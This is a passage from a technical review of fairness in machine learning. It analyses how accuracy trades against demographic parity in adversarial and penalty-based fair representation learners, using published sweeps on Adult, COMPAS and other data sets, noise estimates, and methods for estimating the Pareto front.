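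Islam and colleagues give two explanations for how fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy. A fairness penalty can reduce overfitting, and many networks make the same number of mistakes but spread them differently over the groups, so a designer can choose the one with the fairest spread. In both cases the ordinary network was not on the Pareto front, and once the search reaches the front, fairness can no longer improve without a loss of accuracy. The comparison also favours the fair methods, because the full search trained 960 fair models and only 96 ordinary ones. Islam and colleagues accept that the trade-off generally holds when a strong degree of fairness is required.

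More recent papers also argue that fairness can require little loss of accuracy. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary and fairness-constrained models on five data sets and describes accuracy as stable, with differences of at most 0.06. On two medical data sets, the accuracies were identical. But a loss of six percentage points is not always small. On Adult, it is about two thirds of the difference in accuracy between a good network and a model that always predicts "no".

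*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, argues that accuracy and fairness can improve together. It cites earlier work that improved both by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. Much of the research it discusses defines fairness as similar error rates across groups. That goal conflicts less with accuracy than demographic parity does, because reducing errors for the group that has more of them improves both accuracy and fairness.

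There is reason to distrust any single figure for the accuracy lost to parity, because a small loss measured on one split of a familiar benchmark may not carry over to another population. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which tests one post-processing method in eight evaluations from criminal justice to lending, notes that most studies have tested fairness methods on one data set at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or a set of German credit records, and that comparisons of several methods mostly reuse the same benchmarks. It also cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, in which the results were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets.

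## What happens to error and gap as the weight rises

A single figure for the extra error at parity also doesn't show how that error builds up as the gap shrinks. In the worked example with two groups of equal size, the first half of the reduction in the gap added a quarter of the extra error, and the second half added the rest. A sweep over the weight shows whether a trained network behaves the same way.

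### One sweep on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon reported results for four weights and for a network with no penalty. They trained on 30,162 people and tested on 15,060, with 114 input features per person. The encoder had hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units, and a logistic regression on the last layer predicted income. The adversary passed that layer's 100 outputs through a hidden layer of 50 units to predict sex. Every run used the same learning rate, optimiser, batch size and number of passes through the data, so only the weight on the adversary's loss changed.

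| Fairness weight | Error rate | Joint error | Difference between the groups' error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

A weight of 0.1 barely changes the error rate or the gap. By weight 5, the gap has fallen by 15.7 percentage points and the error rate has risen by only 0.9, which is about 0.06 points of error per point of gap. From weight 5 to weight 50, the gap falls by another 0.4 points and the error rate rises by another 3.5, which is almost nine points of error per point of gap.

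The number of people misclassified in the test set rises by about 136 over the first stretch and by about 527 over the second. Approving 20 more of the roughly 4,900 women would have narrowed the gap as much as the second stretch did.

The joint error and the difference between the groups also give each group's error rate. Among men it goes from 19.5% without a penalty to 20.1% at weight 5 and 23.6% at weight 50. Among women it goes from 8.0% to 9.5% and then 12.4%. (The figures in the last row agree with each other only to within about 0.2 percentage points.)

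### Why the gap falls cheaply and then stops

Zhao and Gordon did not measure what the encoder and the adversary had learned at each weight, so the explanations below are inferences from the training objective and the table.

At a weight of 0.1, if the adversary is the best possible, the penalty on the encoder is 0.1 times the mutual information between the representation and sex, plus a constant. On Adult, a representation that fully reveals sex carries 0.63 nats of information about it. Decisions that copy the recorded incomes carry about 0.025 nats.

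These amounts should be compared with 0.56, the log-loss of a network that gives everyone the same 24.6% probability of a high income. Even perfect predictions, which have a log-loss of zero, would improve on that network by only 0.56.

| Fairness weight | Penalty for revealing sex completely | Penalty for revealing as much as the income labels do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
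| 5 | 3.2 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 32 | 1.25 |

At weight 0.1, removing the information about sex that such decisions carry would lower an encoder's total loss by 0.0025. That is less than half a percent of the reduction that good predictions can achieve, so training barely favors removing that information.

At weights of 1 and 5, the same removal counts 10 and 50 times as much as at 0.1. The encoder can probably start by removing clues that help the adversary a lot and the income predictor very little. The values Husband and Wife, for example, reveal sex almost perfectly, but an encoder that merges them into "married" keeps most of what they indicate about income.

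The table gives some support for an early phase in which the gap falls sharply while the error rate rises little. The gap fell by 15.7 points, so at least 5.1% of people got a different decision. That minimum applies if all the changes were to decisions about women, the smaller group. Since the error rate rose by only 0.9 points, at most 59% of the changed decisions were right before. The network mostly changed decisions that were little better than coin tosses, as the threshold theory predicts for the first part of the Pareto front.

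The gap stops falling after weight 5. One likely reason is that the amount of information about sex in the decisions shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, from about 0.02 units at a gap of 0.19 to about 0.0007 at 0.032. A penalty on information therefore acts much like the squared penalty in the earlier example, which weakens as the gap narrows and never quite closes it.

The error rate keeps rising because the adversary's input contains far more than the final decisions. The 100 numbers in the last hidden layer can reveal sex in ways that do not affect who passes the threshold, and the encoder is penalized for those too. At weight 50, the penalty for leaking 0.011 units of information is as large as the gain from predicting income perfectly. Training therefore pushes the encoder to erase almost anything related to sex, however useful it is for predicting income.

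The encoder may also have overshot, as in the one-parameter example, reversing features instead of removing them. A fixed learning rate makes the five runs comparable but may be too high for the largest weight. Training new adversaries on the frozen encoders would help separate the two causes. The new adversaries should do clearly worse at weight 50 than at weight 5 if the encoder erased the information, but not if it only overshot. Zhao and Gordon report no such test.

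At weight 50, the network still approves some people. Rejecting every man would give an error rate of 31.0%, the men's base rate. The actual rate is 23.6%, so the network must approve at least 7.4% of men. Among women, its error rate is above the 11.3% it would have if it rejected them all, so it approves more women wrongly than rightly. At weight 5, right approvals still outnumbered wrong ones in both groups.

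### Random mixing and the lower bound

Two comparisons help to judge these numbers. The first is with a lottery that picks at random between the unpenalised network's answer and a constant "no". The second is with Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the joint error, which is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap.

| Fairness weight | Error rate | Error rate of a lottery with about the same gap | Joint error | Lower bound on the joint error |
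|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.3% | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 23.1% | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.3% | 0.360 | 0.169 |

At weight 5, the lottery would use the unpenalised network for about 17% of people and answer "no" for the rest. Its error rate would be 6.5 percentage points higher than the trained network's, so training with the adversary is clearly better than the lottery at this weight.

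The weight-50 network also does better than this lottery, but it does worse than one that uses the weight-5 network for a random 87.5% of people and answers "no" to the other 12.5%. That second lottery has the same gap as the weight-50 network, 0.028, but an error rate of 17.6% instead of 20.1%. A designer who can accept lotteries therefore has no reason to choose the weight-50 network. One who can't would have to value a small reduction in the gap very highly to choose it, since its gap is only 0.4 percentage points below the weight-5 network's.

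A lottery can also replace the network at weight 1. Randomly assigning 52% of people to the unpenalised network and the rest to the weight-5 network gives a gap of 0.113 and an error rate of 16.1%, compared with the 16.2% observed at weight 1. The measured curve is therefore close to a straight line between no penalty and weight 5. The best possible curve should bend, with later reductions in the gap raising the error rate more than earlier ones, but three points this close together are too few to show it.

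The lower bound poorly explains where the error rises. From no penalty to weight 5, the bound rises by 0.157 and the joint error by 0.020. From weight 5 to weight 50, the bound rises by 0.004 and the joint error by 0.065. The results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon say, because no joint error falls below its bound. But at weight 50 the joint error is 0.360, while the bound requires only about 0.17. The network at weight 5 has nearly the same gap and a joint error 0.065 lower, so differing base rates do not force that much error on a classifier with this gap.

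### How much of the table is noise

Zhao and Gordon report one number per weight, without repeated runs or error bars. The size of the test set still allows an estimate of the sampling noise, the variation that would come from testing the same network on different people. With men's and women's approval rates r_m and r_w, and n_m and n_w people in the two groups, the standard error of the gap is

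√( r_m(1 − r_m)/n_m + r_w(1 − r_w)/n_w )

The test set has about 10,100 men and 4,900 women. If both approval rates are between 15% and 20%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.007. The women contribute two thirds of the variance because there are fewer of them.

The gaps of 0.032 and 0.028 differ by 0.004, which is too little to tell them apart. Using the same test set for both networks cancels some of the noise, but their error rates differ by 3.5 points, so their predictions must differ for at least 3.5% of people. That alone gives the difference between the gaps a standard error of about 0.003, and more differing predictions would make it larger. As far as this test can show, the 527 extra mistakes may have come with no real reduction in the gap.

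The standard error of the overall error rate is about 0.003, so the rise from 0.157 to 0.159 could be sampling noise, but the rise from 0.166 to 0.201 is far too large to be. The difference between the groups' error rates goes from 0.115 to 0.106 and back up to 0.112, with a standard error of about 0.006. The table therefore does not establish a trend, though Zhao and Gordon describe the difference as gradually decreasing.

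This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, but a larger study provides a check. In *FFB*, a benchmark of methods that add fairness to training, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an unpenalised network on Adult ten times with different data splits and random seeds. The parity gap for sex averaged 16.67 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.69, close to the estimate above. Their average is 2.2 points below the 18.9 that Zhao and Gordon measured. That difference is larger than the noise and may come from how the data were prepared.

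The noise is much worse on some other standard data sets.

| Data set | People | Sensitive attribute | Gap without a penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer census income task | 195,665 | Sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| Adult | 45,222 | Sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Sex | 13.4 ± 2.5 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German credit records | 1,000 | Sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| German credit records | 1,000 | Age | 12.2 ± 6.0 |

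On the German credit data, a sweep with a single run per weight could easily show the gap falling even if the weight had no effect. Han and colleagues advise against using that data set to compare fairness methods.

Noise also keeps the average measured gap above zero, because the gap is an absolute value and errors in either direction make it positive. A classifier with exact parity in the population still has an average gap of about 0.8 standard errors in a test, or about half a percentage point on a test set the size of Zhao and Gordon's. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.71 ± 0.40 points over ten splits of Adult for the Prejudice Remover, which penalises the mutual information between predictions and sex. Exact parity would give roughly the same result, so raising the weight further could hardly reduce the measured gap, but it could still raise the error rate.

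Over the same ten splits, the penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy left a gap of 2.47 ± 0.52 points, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty 2.42 ± 0.85, and HSIC, a kernel measure of how strongly predictions depend on sex, 2.66 ± 0.54. These gaps are practically the same, so they give little reason to prefer one method. The accuracies, 81.9%, 83.3% and 82.9% respectively, give a better reason, though they too vary by a few tenths of a point from split to split.

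### The same shape in newer learners

Kenfack and colleagues' sweep covers far more data. Their model is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. They pretrained it on 300,000 synthetic data sets, picking one column at random in each as the sensitive attribute, with a gradient reversal layer in front of the adversary. The fairness weight therefore acts only during pretraining, and the finished model is used on every task.

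The tests used 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, one for each combination of five outcomes, three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight US states. They also used 12 tasks from other sources, including Adult and COMPAS. The figures are averages over the tasks and three random seeds.

| Fairness weight | Error rate, 120 tasks | Gap, 120 tasks | Error rate, 12 tasks | Gap, 12 tasks |
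|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not reported | not reported | 24.7% | 0.052 |
| 0.7 | 27.1% | 0.077 | 24.8% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 0.075 | not reported | not reported |
| 10 | 28.9% | 0.063 | 26.6% | 0.021 |
| 25 | 31.2% | 0.059 | 29.2% | 0.011 |

Here too, the first increases in the weight narrow the gap with little added error. On ten of the tasks, Kenfack and colleagues compared the model at weight 0.7 with one that had the same architecture and training budget but no fairness components. The two had very similar accuracy, and the fair model had a consistently smaller gap.

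At the end of the curve, error rises more than the gap falls. On the 120 tasks, raising the weight from 10 to 25 adds 2.3 points of error and removes 0.4 points of gap. On the 12 other tasks, the same step adds 2.6 points of error and removes 1.0 point of gap, so the weight still reduces the gap there, but by less per point of added error than before. The step from 0.7 to 10 removed 2.8 points of gap and added 1.8 points of error.

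Part of the demographic parity gap of 0.059 that remains on the 120 tasks may be noise. Each task has between 3,500 and 12,000 records, a fifth of which are used for testing. With 1,500 test records split equally between two groups and an approval rate of 50%, a classifier with exact parity would still show an average gap of about 0.02. If one group made up only 5% of those records, the average would be closer to 0.05. Some of the tasks compare Black and White residents of Maine and Hawaii, where one group is likely to be small. Averaging over many tasks does not remove this noise, because absolute gaps cannot cancel out. Raising the weight may therefore have reduced the true gap more than the table suggests, although the equal opportunity gap, which is also noisy, halved from 0.051 to 0.025 between weights 10 and 25.

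Kenfack and colleagues also ran a test that Zhao and Gordon's sweep lacks. On income data from Alabama, they trained new classifiers to guess the sensitive attribute from the model's representations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.783 on the raw data, 0.746 for the model without fairness training and 0.542 at weight 25. Here a high weight removed most of the information about the group. This makes erasure a more plausible explanation for the rising error in other adversarial sweeps, though it can't rule out overshooting in a different network.

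The bend also appears without an adversary, when the penalty is applied to the predictions. Liu and colleagues swept several such penalties and measured the gap at each level of accuracy. On Adult, the gap rose abruptly at around 82% accuracy for most of the methods that had kept it small at lower accuracy, and at around 85% for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. The corresponding figures were 63% and 65.5% on COMPAS, and 81% and 81.5% on the newer census income task. This is the same curve with the weight falling as accuracy rises, so the gap changes little over a long stretch and then rises sharply as the penalty becomes too weak.

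*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 0.0255 on Adult, compared with 0.1855 for a plain network, while accuracy is 84.4% instead of 84.5%. The method uses contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to paired people and different ones to others. It pairs each high-earning man with a randomly chosen high-earning woman, and everyone else with a person of the same sex and income class. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the gaps are the largest of the five.

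If these figures describe typical runs, the gap fell by 16 points while error rose by only 0.1 points. At least 5% of decisions must have changed, and at most about 51% of those can have been correct before. That is possible, but it is a much better trade-off than other methods achieved on the same data. Part of the difference comes from the weak baseline, since the plain network of Liu and colleagues reached 85.6% accuracy, 1.2 points above the fair network.

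Tayebi and colleagues also argue that their method needs no fairness weight, because the share of pairs that cross between the sexes determines the trade-off, but their proof has a sign error. Its decomposition *adds* the information about sex that remains once income is known, so minimising the contrastive loss would reward this information, though less strongly when more pairs cross. The error does not change the measured reduction in the gap, but the theorem does not explain that reduction.

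There is still an adjustable weight in their objective, and it multiplies the prediction loss:

total loss = α × prediction loss + contrastive loss

Raising α therefore favours accuracy, and the fairness weight in the usual sense is 1/α. In a sweep on Adult, they scored each α by the area beyond the trade-off curve. The score levelled off once α exceeded 1, so changing the fairness weight below 1 had little effect on the quality of the trade-off. In Zhao and Gordon's sweep, raising the weight favours fairness instead, so the two sweeps run in opposite directions.

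### When the weight stops controlling the gap

Adversarial training is often less orderly than it looks in Zhao and Gordon's table. For their benchmark, Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image data sets, covering penalties on group differences, penalties on statistical dependence, and adversaries with gradient reversal. They conclude that the weight generally controls the trade-off, though adversarial training is apparently the exception. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, likewise note that fairness weights in networks for graph data need extensive tuning and that adversaries add instability.

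Raising the weight of a more direct penalty can also widen the gap. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult between 0.0001 and 0.1. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gap from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points, but raising it to 0.1 widened the gap considerably. They give no reason for the reversal. They describe the trade-off as smooth except at very large weights, but 0.1 is a small weight in a search that extended to 150. A designer who tried only 0.01 and 0.1 would miss the smaller gap at 0.05.

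Multiplying the weight of the ordinary penalty on large parameters by 10,000 also lowered the gap, from 7.2 to 4.2 points, although that penalty contains no information about groups. Two sweeps over the same fairness weights can therefore produce different gaps if they weight this penalty differently.

On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues report that the maximum mean discrepancy penalty left a gap of over 14 points when the settings favoured accuracy, while the plain network, with no penalty, averaged 13.2. They suggest that fairness becomes harder to optimise when the prediction loss dominates. Noise is a simpler explanation, since the plain network's gap had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten splits.

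In another sweep, changing the fairness setting had no visible effect. Kenfack and colleagues compared their model with exponentiated gradient, a method that trains a classifier repeatedly on reweighted data and makes each decision with one of the resulting classifiers, chosen at random. It has the user set a tolerance for unfairness instead of a weight. Kenfack and colleagues tried 11 tolerances for demographic parity, from 0.01 to 0.90, on the 12 tasks.

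| Tolerance | Error rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.2% | 0.068 |
| 0.07 | 22.3% | 0.062 |
| 0.50 | 22.3% | 0.062 |
| 0.70 | 22.2% | 0.072 |
| 0.90 | 22.3% | 0.066 |
| No fairness method | 22.0% | 0.100 |

A tolerance of 0.90 permits almost any gap, so the results there should match those without a fairness method. Instead, the gap stayed between 0.062 and 0.072 at every tolerance. Something in the procedure reduced the gap, but the tolerance evidently did not control it, perhaps because of how the software applied the setting. This sweep is weak evidence of how well the method could perform at small gaps, and the comparison makes the foundation model, which reached a gap of 0.011, look better than it should.

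Whether a stronger setting narrows the gap can also depend on the downstream classifier. Kenfack and colleagues tested two older preprocessing methods at 19 settings from 0.01 to 1.0, using income data from Alabama and three seeds. One was the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. With sex as the sensitive attribute and boosted decision trees as the downstream classifier, the foundation model's representations gave better trade-offs than the prototypes throughout. The other method, Correlation Remover, removes only the linear relationship between each feature and the sensitive attribute. It worked best with a linear classifier, but it made the gap much wider with boosted trees. Trees can use combinations of features that the method leaves untouched, so a stronger setting does not guarantee a smaller gap with them.

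Unequal group sizes can weaken an adversary's signal in a similar way. Madras and colleagues give an example in which one group makes up 95% of the population and the representation is a single bit. The bit is 1 for 3.2% of the large group and 40% of the small one, so a vendor who approves everyone with a 1 produces a gap of 0.368. But even among people with a 1, only 40% belong to the small group. An adversary trained with log-loss therefore predicts the large group for everyone when its output is reduced to yes or no, and so detects no difference between the groups.

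Madras and colleagues' conclusion that log-loss misguides the adversary is a little too strong, because the adversary's probabilities still differ between the two values of the bit. Access to the bit lowers the adversary's log-loss from 0.199 to 0.167, which gives the encoder a training signal. But that signal is only about 0.03 for a gap of 0.368, so a weight that works with balanced groups may be far too small here. The score they use instead counts both groups equally and captures the full 0.368.

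The researchers tested both kinds of adversary on the Adult dataset with fairness weights from 0.1 to 4, using small networks with 8 hidden units and 8 numbers in the representation. At small gaps, the adversary with the equal-group score gave higher accuracy. Elsewhere the improvement was uneven, which the researchers attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

The published curves probably make training look smoother than it was. Madras and colleagues trained each encoder for 1,000 passes through the data and saved a copy every 50 passes. They trained seven classifiers with different random seeds on each copy, then kept the copy with the lowest median of error plus gap on validation data. They trained seven more classifiers on the chosen encoder, took the median results, and plotted only the Pareto front of these medians over all the weights.

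These choices are reasonable for finding a good encoder, but together they hide how the weight affects error and gap. Choosing the lowest sum of the two accepts up to one point of added error for each point cut from the gap. That is about 17 times the error that Zhao and Gordon's learner added per point of gap removed, up to weight 5. Every point on the curve therefore reflects this fixed preference as well as the weight used in training. The seven seeds vary the classifier on a frozen encoder, so their median does not show how much retraining the encoder would change the result. A Pareto front also drops every weight that did worse than another on both measures. In Zhao and Gordon's sweep, this rule would have removed the run at weight 0.1, where error and gap were both slightly higher than with no penalty.

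## How close learned representations come to the best possible curve

Researchers can measure a learner's trade-off curve by training the learner and testing it on new people. The Pareto front, the best curve that any rule could reach, depends on the true label probabilities, which are unknown. Researchers therefore have to estimate the front, and their estimate can lie above or below it. A learner may be far from the true front even if it outperforms other learners or matches the estimated front.

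### One number for a whole sweep

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, reduce a sweep to a single score, the area over the parity–accuracy curve. It measures how many requirements the learner can meet, where a requirement combines a largest acceptable gap with a lowest acceptable accuracy. The calculation has five steps:

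1. Drop every model whose gap is larger than the gap in the true labels.
2. Drop every model that another model beats on both accuracy and gap.
3. Subtract the accuracy of always predicting the majority class from each remaining accuracy.
4. Sort the models by gap and draw a bar from each model's gap to the next one's. The bar's height is the accuracy of the model with the smaller gap, because the next model would break any limit in between.
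5. Add up the bars and divide by the area that a classifier with access to the true labels would cover.

In Zhao and Gordon's sweep on Adult, for example, the run at weight 0.1 is excluded because the unpenalised network has both a lower error rate and a smaller demographic parity gap. Always predicting "no" gives an error rate of 24.6%, so a network with an error rate of 16.6% is recorded as a reduction of 0.080.

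| Limit on the gap | Best available network | Accuracy above always "no" | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.028 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.028 to 0.032 | Weight 50 | 0.045 | 0.0002 |
| 0.032 to 0.113 | Weight 5 | 0.080 | 0.0065 |
| 0.113 to 0.189 | Weight 1 | 0.084 | 0.0064 |
| 0.189 to 0.197 | No penalty | 0.089 | 0.0007 |

The bars add up to 0.0138. A classifier given every label could meet a limit G by approving extra women, with an error of 0.327 × (0.197 − G). It would cover an area of 0.0421, so the score is 0.0138 / 0.0421, or about 0.33.

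A score of 1 is unattainable on Adult. Even a learner that kept the unpenalised network's 15.7% error at every gap down to zero would score only 0.42, because the divisor is calculated as if the labels were known perfectly. The network at weight 50 adds 0.004 to the score. If the score also counted classifiers that choose at random between the networks' predictions and a constant "no", it would rise to 0.36.

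Gupta and colleagues used this score to compare their learner, FCRL, with five others. FCRL maximises the information that the representation carries about the label once the group is known, minus β times the information it carries about the group. The training predictor receives the group directly, so the representation does not need to encode it.

To compute the penalty, they take all the information that the representation carries about a person's record and subtract the part that distinguishes people within the same group. The remainder is information about the group, and they prove that it limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier built on the representation. In the main experiments, however, they doubled the subtracted part because this worked better. With that change, the penalty is no longer an upper bound on the information about the group, so the guarantee does not apply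 to the penalty they minimised.

Every encoder in the comparison produced eight numbers per person. Gupta and colleagues froze each encoder, rescaled its output to a common mean and spread, and trained a new network with 50 hidden units on the result. They did this five times and reported the average accuracy and the largest gap across the runs. Besides Adult, they used Heritage Health, which has about 51,000 patients. The task there is to predict an index of ten-year survival, and the sensitive attribute is age, split into nine bands. The gap for this dataset is the largest difference between any two bands.

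| Method | Settings tried | Score on Adult | Score on Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | about 30 | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| MIFR, by Song and colleagues | 30 | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| CVIB, an information penalty without an adversary | 57 | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues | 10 | 0.155 | only handles two groups |
| MaxEnt-ARL, adversarial | 10 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 90 | 0.087 | 0.156 |

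The number of settings matters because an extra model can increase a method's area but never reduce it. LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL might have scored higher with 30 settings each. Adversarial Forgetting had the most settings and still came last on Adult, so a lack of settings doesn't explain its low score there.

Several methods could not cover the full range of demographic parity gaps. On Adult, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting never reached a low gap with any downstream classifier, and some of their models had a larger gap than an ordinary network. On Heritage Health, MaxEnt-ARL scored zero, meaning it produced no useful model with a gap below that of the labels. MIFR nearly matched FCRL at small gaps on Adult, but its accuracy did not improve when larger gaps were allowed. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that removes information about the whole record.

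The downstream classifier also changes the ranking. LAFTR scored 0.264 on Adult with a support vector machine, ahead of MIFR's 0.249, but only 0.089 with a random forest, where MIFR scored 0.231. FCRL stayed between 0.246 and 0.327 with all five classifiers. The area therefore measures the encoder and classifier together, so the 0.33 for Zhao and Gordon's sweep does not show that their learner is better than FCRL. They measured the classifier they had trained with the encoder, which is an easier test.

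### Estimating the front by training

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate how much learners could still improve, which ranking them against each other does not show. Their method, U-FaTE, trains networks to trace two trade-off curves. The data-space trade-off is the best curve available from the features, and the label-space trade-off is the best one for a classifier that knows the labels.

U-FaTE has a feature extractor, which is a neural network, and an encoder on top of it. Training maximises

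(1 − λ) × (dependence between Z and the label) − λ × (dependence between Z and the group)

with λ between 0 and 1. A kernel measure that also detects nonlinear relationships supplies both dependence terms. For fixed features, the best encoder has an exact solution, which comes from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix. Each training step solves for the encoder and then moves the feature extractor along the gradient. A classifier trained on the finished representation gives one pair of accuracy and gap, and repeating the procedure over λ gives the data-space curve. For the label-space curve, the network receives the true label and the group as inputs too.

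One test used FairFace, a collection of face photographs. The task was to predict sex, and the sensitive attribute was race, divided into seven groups.

| | Accuracy | Parity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ARL, adversarial | 92.5% | 6.1 |
| FairHSIC, kernel penalty | 91.4% | 5.9 |
| OptNet-ARL, adversary with an exact solution | 93.3% | 5.8 |
| Estimated data-space trade-off | 94.4% | 3.1 |
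| Estimated label-space trade-off | 100% | 3.1 |

The best of the three learners was only 1.1 points less accurate than the data-space estimate, but its demographic parity gap was nearly twice as large. The label-space classifier makes no mistakes, so its 3.1-point gap is the gap in the labels.

On CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on census records from Washington State, most methods came close to the best accuracy but could not cover all levels of fairness. The adversarial method covered all levels, but its results varied the most between runs. For demographic parity, the two estimated curves differed in accuracy by up to about 20 points.

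Two errors affect the data-space estimate in opposite directions. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted it on all the available records without a separate test set, so it may show a better trade-off than any learner could achieve on new people. But U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best network, and they expect the estimate to fall short of the best possible trade-off.

The same graphs also show more than 1,000 existing image models. More than 900 came from a public library of models trained on labelled images, and a simple classifier made predictions from each model's representation. The other 100 or so were CLIP models, which match images to text descriptions and needed no training on the task. On CelebA, where the task was detecting high cheekbones, the CLIP models were inaccurate and far from the data-space curve. The best of the others reached the curve, but only where the parity gap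 exceeded 20 points.

This result shows what a designer gets by using an existing model as is. It provides little evidence about fair representation learning, because these models were trained without a fairness penalty.

On FairFace, a few of the pre-trained models did better on equalized odds than the estimated data-space trade-off. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that the large data sets behind these models supplied information that FairFace lacks. That is plausible, but a suboptimal estimate could also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

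### Estimating the front from label probabilities

In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) compute the Pareto front without training representations. They prove that there is an optimal representation in which each value of Z comes from at most one kind of record in each group. Records with the same label probability can be treated as one kind, so finding the best encoder means choosing how to pair label probabilities in one group with those in the other.

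Their method, MIFPO, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for each group and calibrate it, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have positive labels.
2. Sort each group's scores into bins.
3. Find the split of the bins into pairs that gives the lowest error while keeping the total variation distance between the groups' representations below a limit.

In an earlier example with two groups of equal size, everyone in group 0 has a label probability of 0.4, while half of group 1 has 0.8 and the other half has 0. The encoder can achieve exact parity by sending a random half of group 0 to the same value of Z as the people with 0.8, and the rest to the same value as the people with 0. The average label probability is then 0.6 at the first value and 0.2 at the second. A classifier that approves only people at the first value misclassifies 40% of them and 20% of the others,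 or 30% overall. This equals the lowest error possible at parity for a single decision.

This agreement is expected, because Kozdoba and colleagues prove that the front for representations, which limits the gap of every possible vendor, is the same as the front for a single decision. A decision is itself a representation with two values, and the total variation distance between the groups is then exactly the parity gap. Conversely, no classifier on a representation can have a gap larger than the total variation distance between the groups. If only one prediction task matters, protecting against every vendor therefore requires no further loss of accuracy in principle, because the impartial party can release only the decision. But a representation with two values is useless for most other tasks.

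Kozdoba and colleagues compared this front with the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues on three benchmarks (Health, Crime and Law). The flows had higher errors at the gaps they reached, and they did not reach the full range of gaps. On Law, where the two groups had similar score distributions, the front was nearly flat, so narrowing the gap barely raised the error. The solver for step 3 is guaranteed to find the best solution only at exact parity, where the problem becomes a linear program. If it misses the best solution elsewhere, the estimated error will be too high, and the flows will look closer to the true front than they are.

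Sharma and colleagues need even less information. Their method uses only each person's group and *soft label*, an estimate of the label probability, without the features. They split the people into two sets. They use the group shares in one set and a weight λ to set a threshold for each group. On the other set, they calculate the gap from the shares of people above the thresholds, and the error by using the soft labels to add up the expected mistakes of each decision.

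A bisection search then looks for a weight that brings the gap within a chosen tolerance. It starts at the midpoint between zero and the larger group's population share. If the gap is still too large, the search continues in the upper half of the range. If the gap has changed sign and is outside the tolerance, the search continues in the lower half. The printed algorithm mistakenly swaps these two updates. Every weight the search tries also gives a point on the curve.

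Thresholds are harder to estimate for small groups. According to their theorem, about 19,000 records are enough to estimate the threshold for women in Adult to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, at λ = 0.1. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a threshold shift of the same size would require about 800,000 records. These bounds are conservative, and far fewer records may be enough in practice.

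Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three sources of soft labels. For synthetic data, they could calculate the exact probabilities. For CIFAR-10H, a set of small images, they averaged about 50 human labels per image and used one grouping of the image classes as the label and another as the sensitive attribute. For Adult, they used the scores of a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, their curve had the least variance and lay below those of exponentiated gradient and two other fairness methods. MIFPO's curve was even lower in almost all cases.

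They attribute the disagreement to MIFPO optimising a different lower bound, but this is hard to reconcile with the proof that the two fronts coincide. With exact probabilities, both methods should give the same curve, so the difference more likely comes from the computation. For example, MIFPO sorts probabilities into bins, and it chooses and scores its solution on the same data.

Both methods can also misplace the front if the probabilities are wrong. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to people of whom only 70% have positive labels, the estimated error for them is 10%, when the best achievable may be 30%. The front then comes out too low. A calibrated model can make the front too high if it overlooks useful features. If it gives 0.6 to a group in which half the people have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the estimated error is 40%, although a better model could reach 20%.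 On Adult, the estimated front therefore depends on how well a logistic regression predicts income.

| Estimate | What it bounds | Group membership at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Data-space trade-off, Dehdashtian and colleagues | Decisions from a representation trained to hide the group | Not an input |
| Label-space trade-off, Dehdashtian and colleagues | The same, for an encoder that knows the labels | An input, along with the true label |
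| MIFPO, Kozdoba and colleagues | Representations, and so every vendor's decisions | The encoder sees it |
| Soft-label bisection, Sharma and colleagues | A single decision | The classifier sees it |

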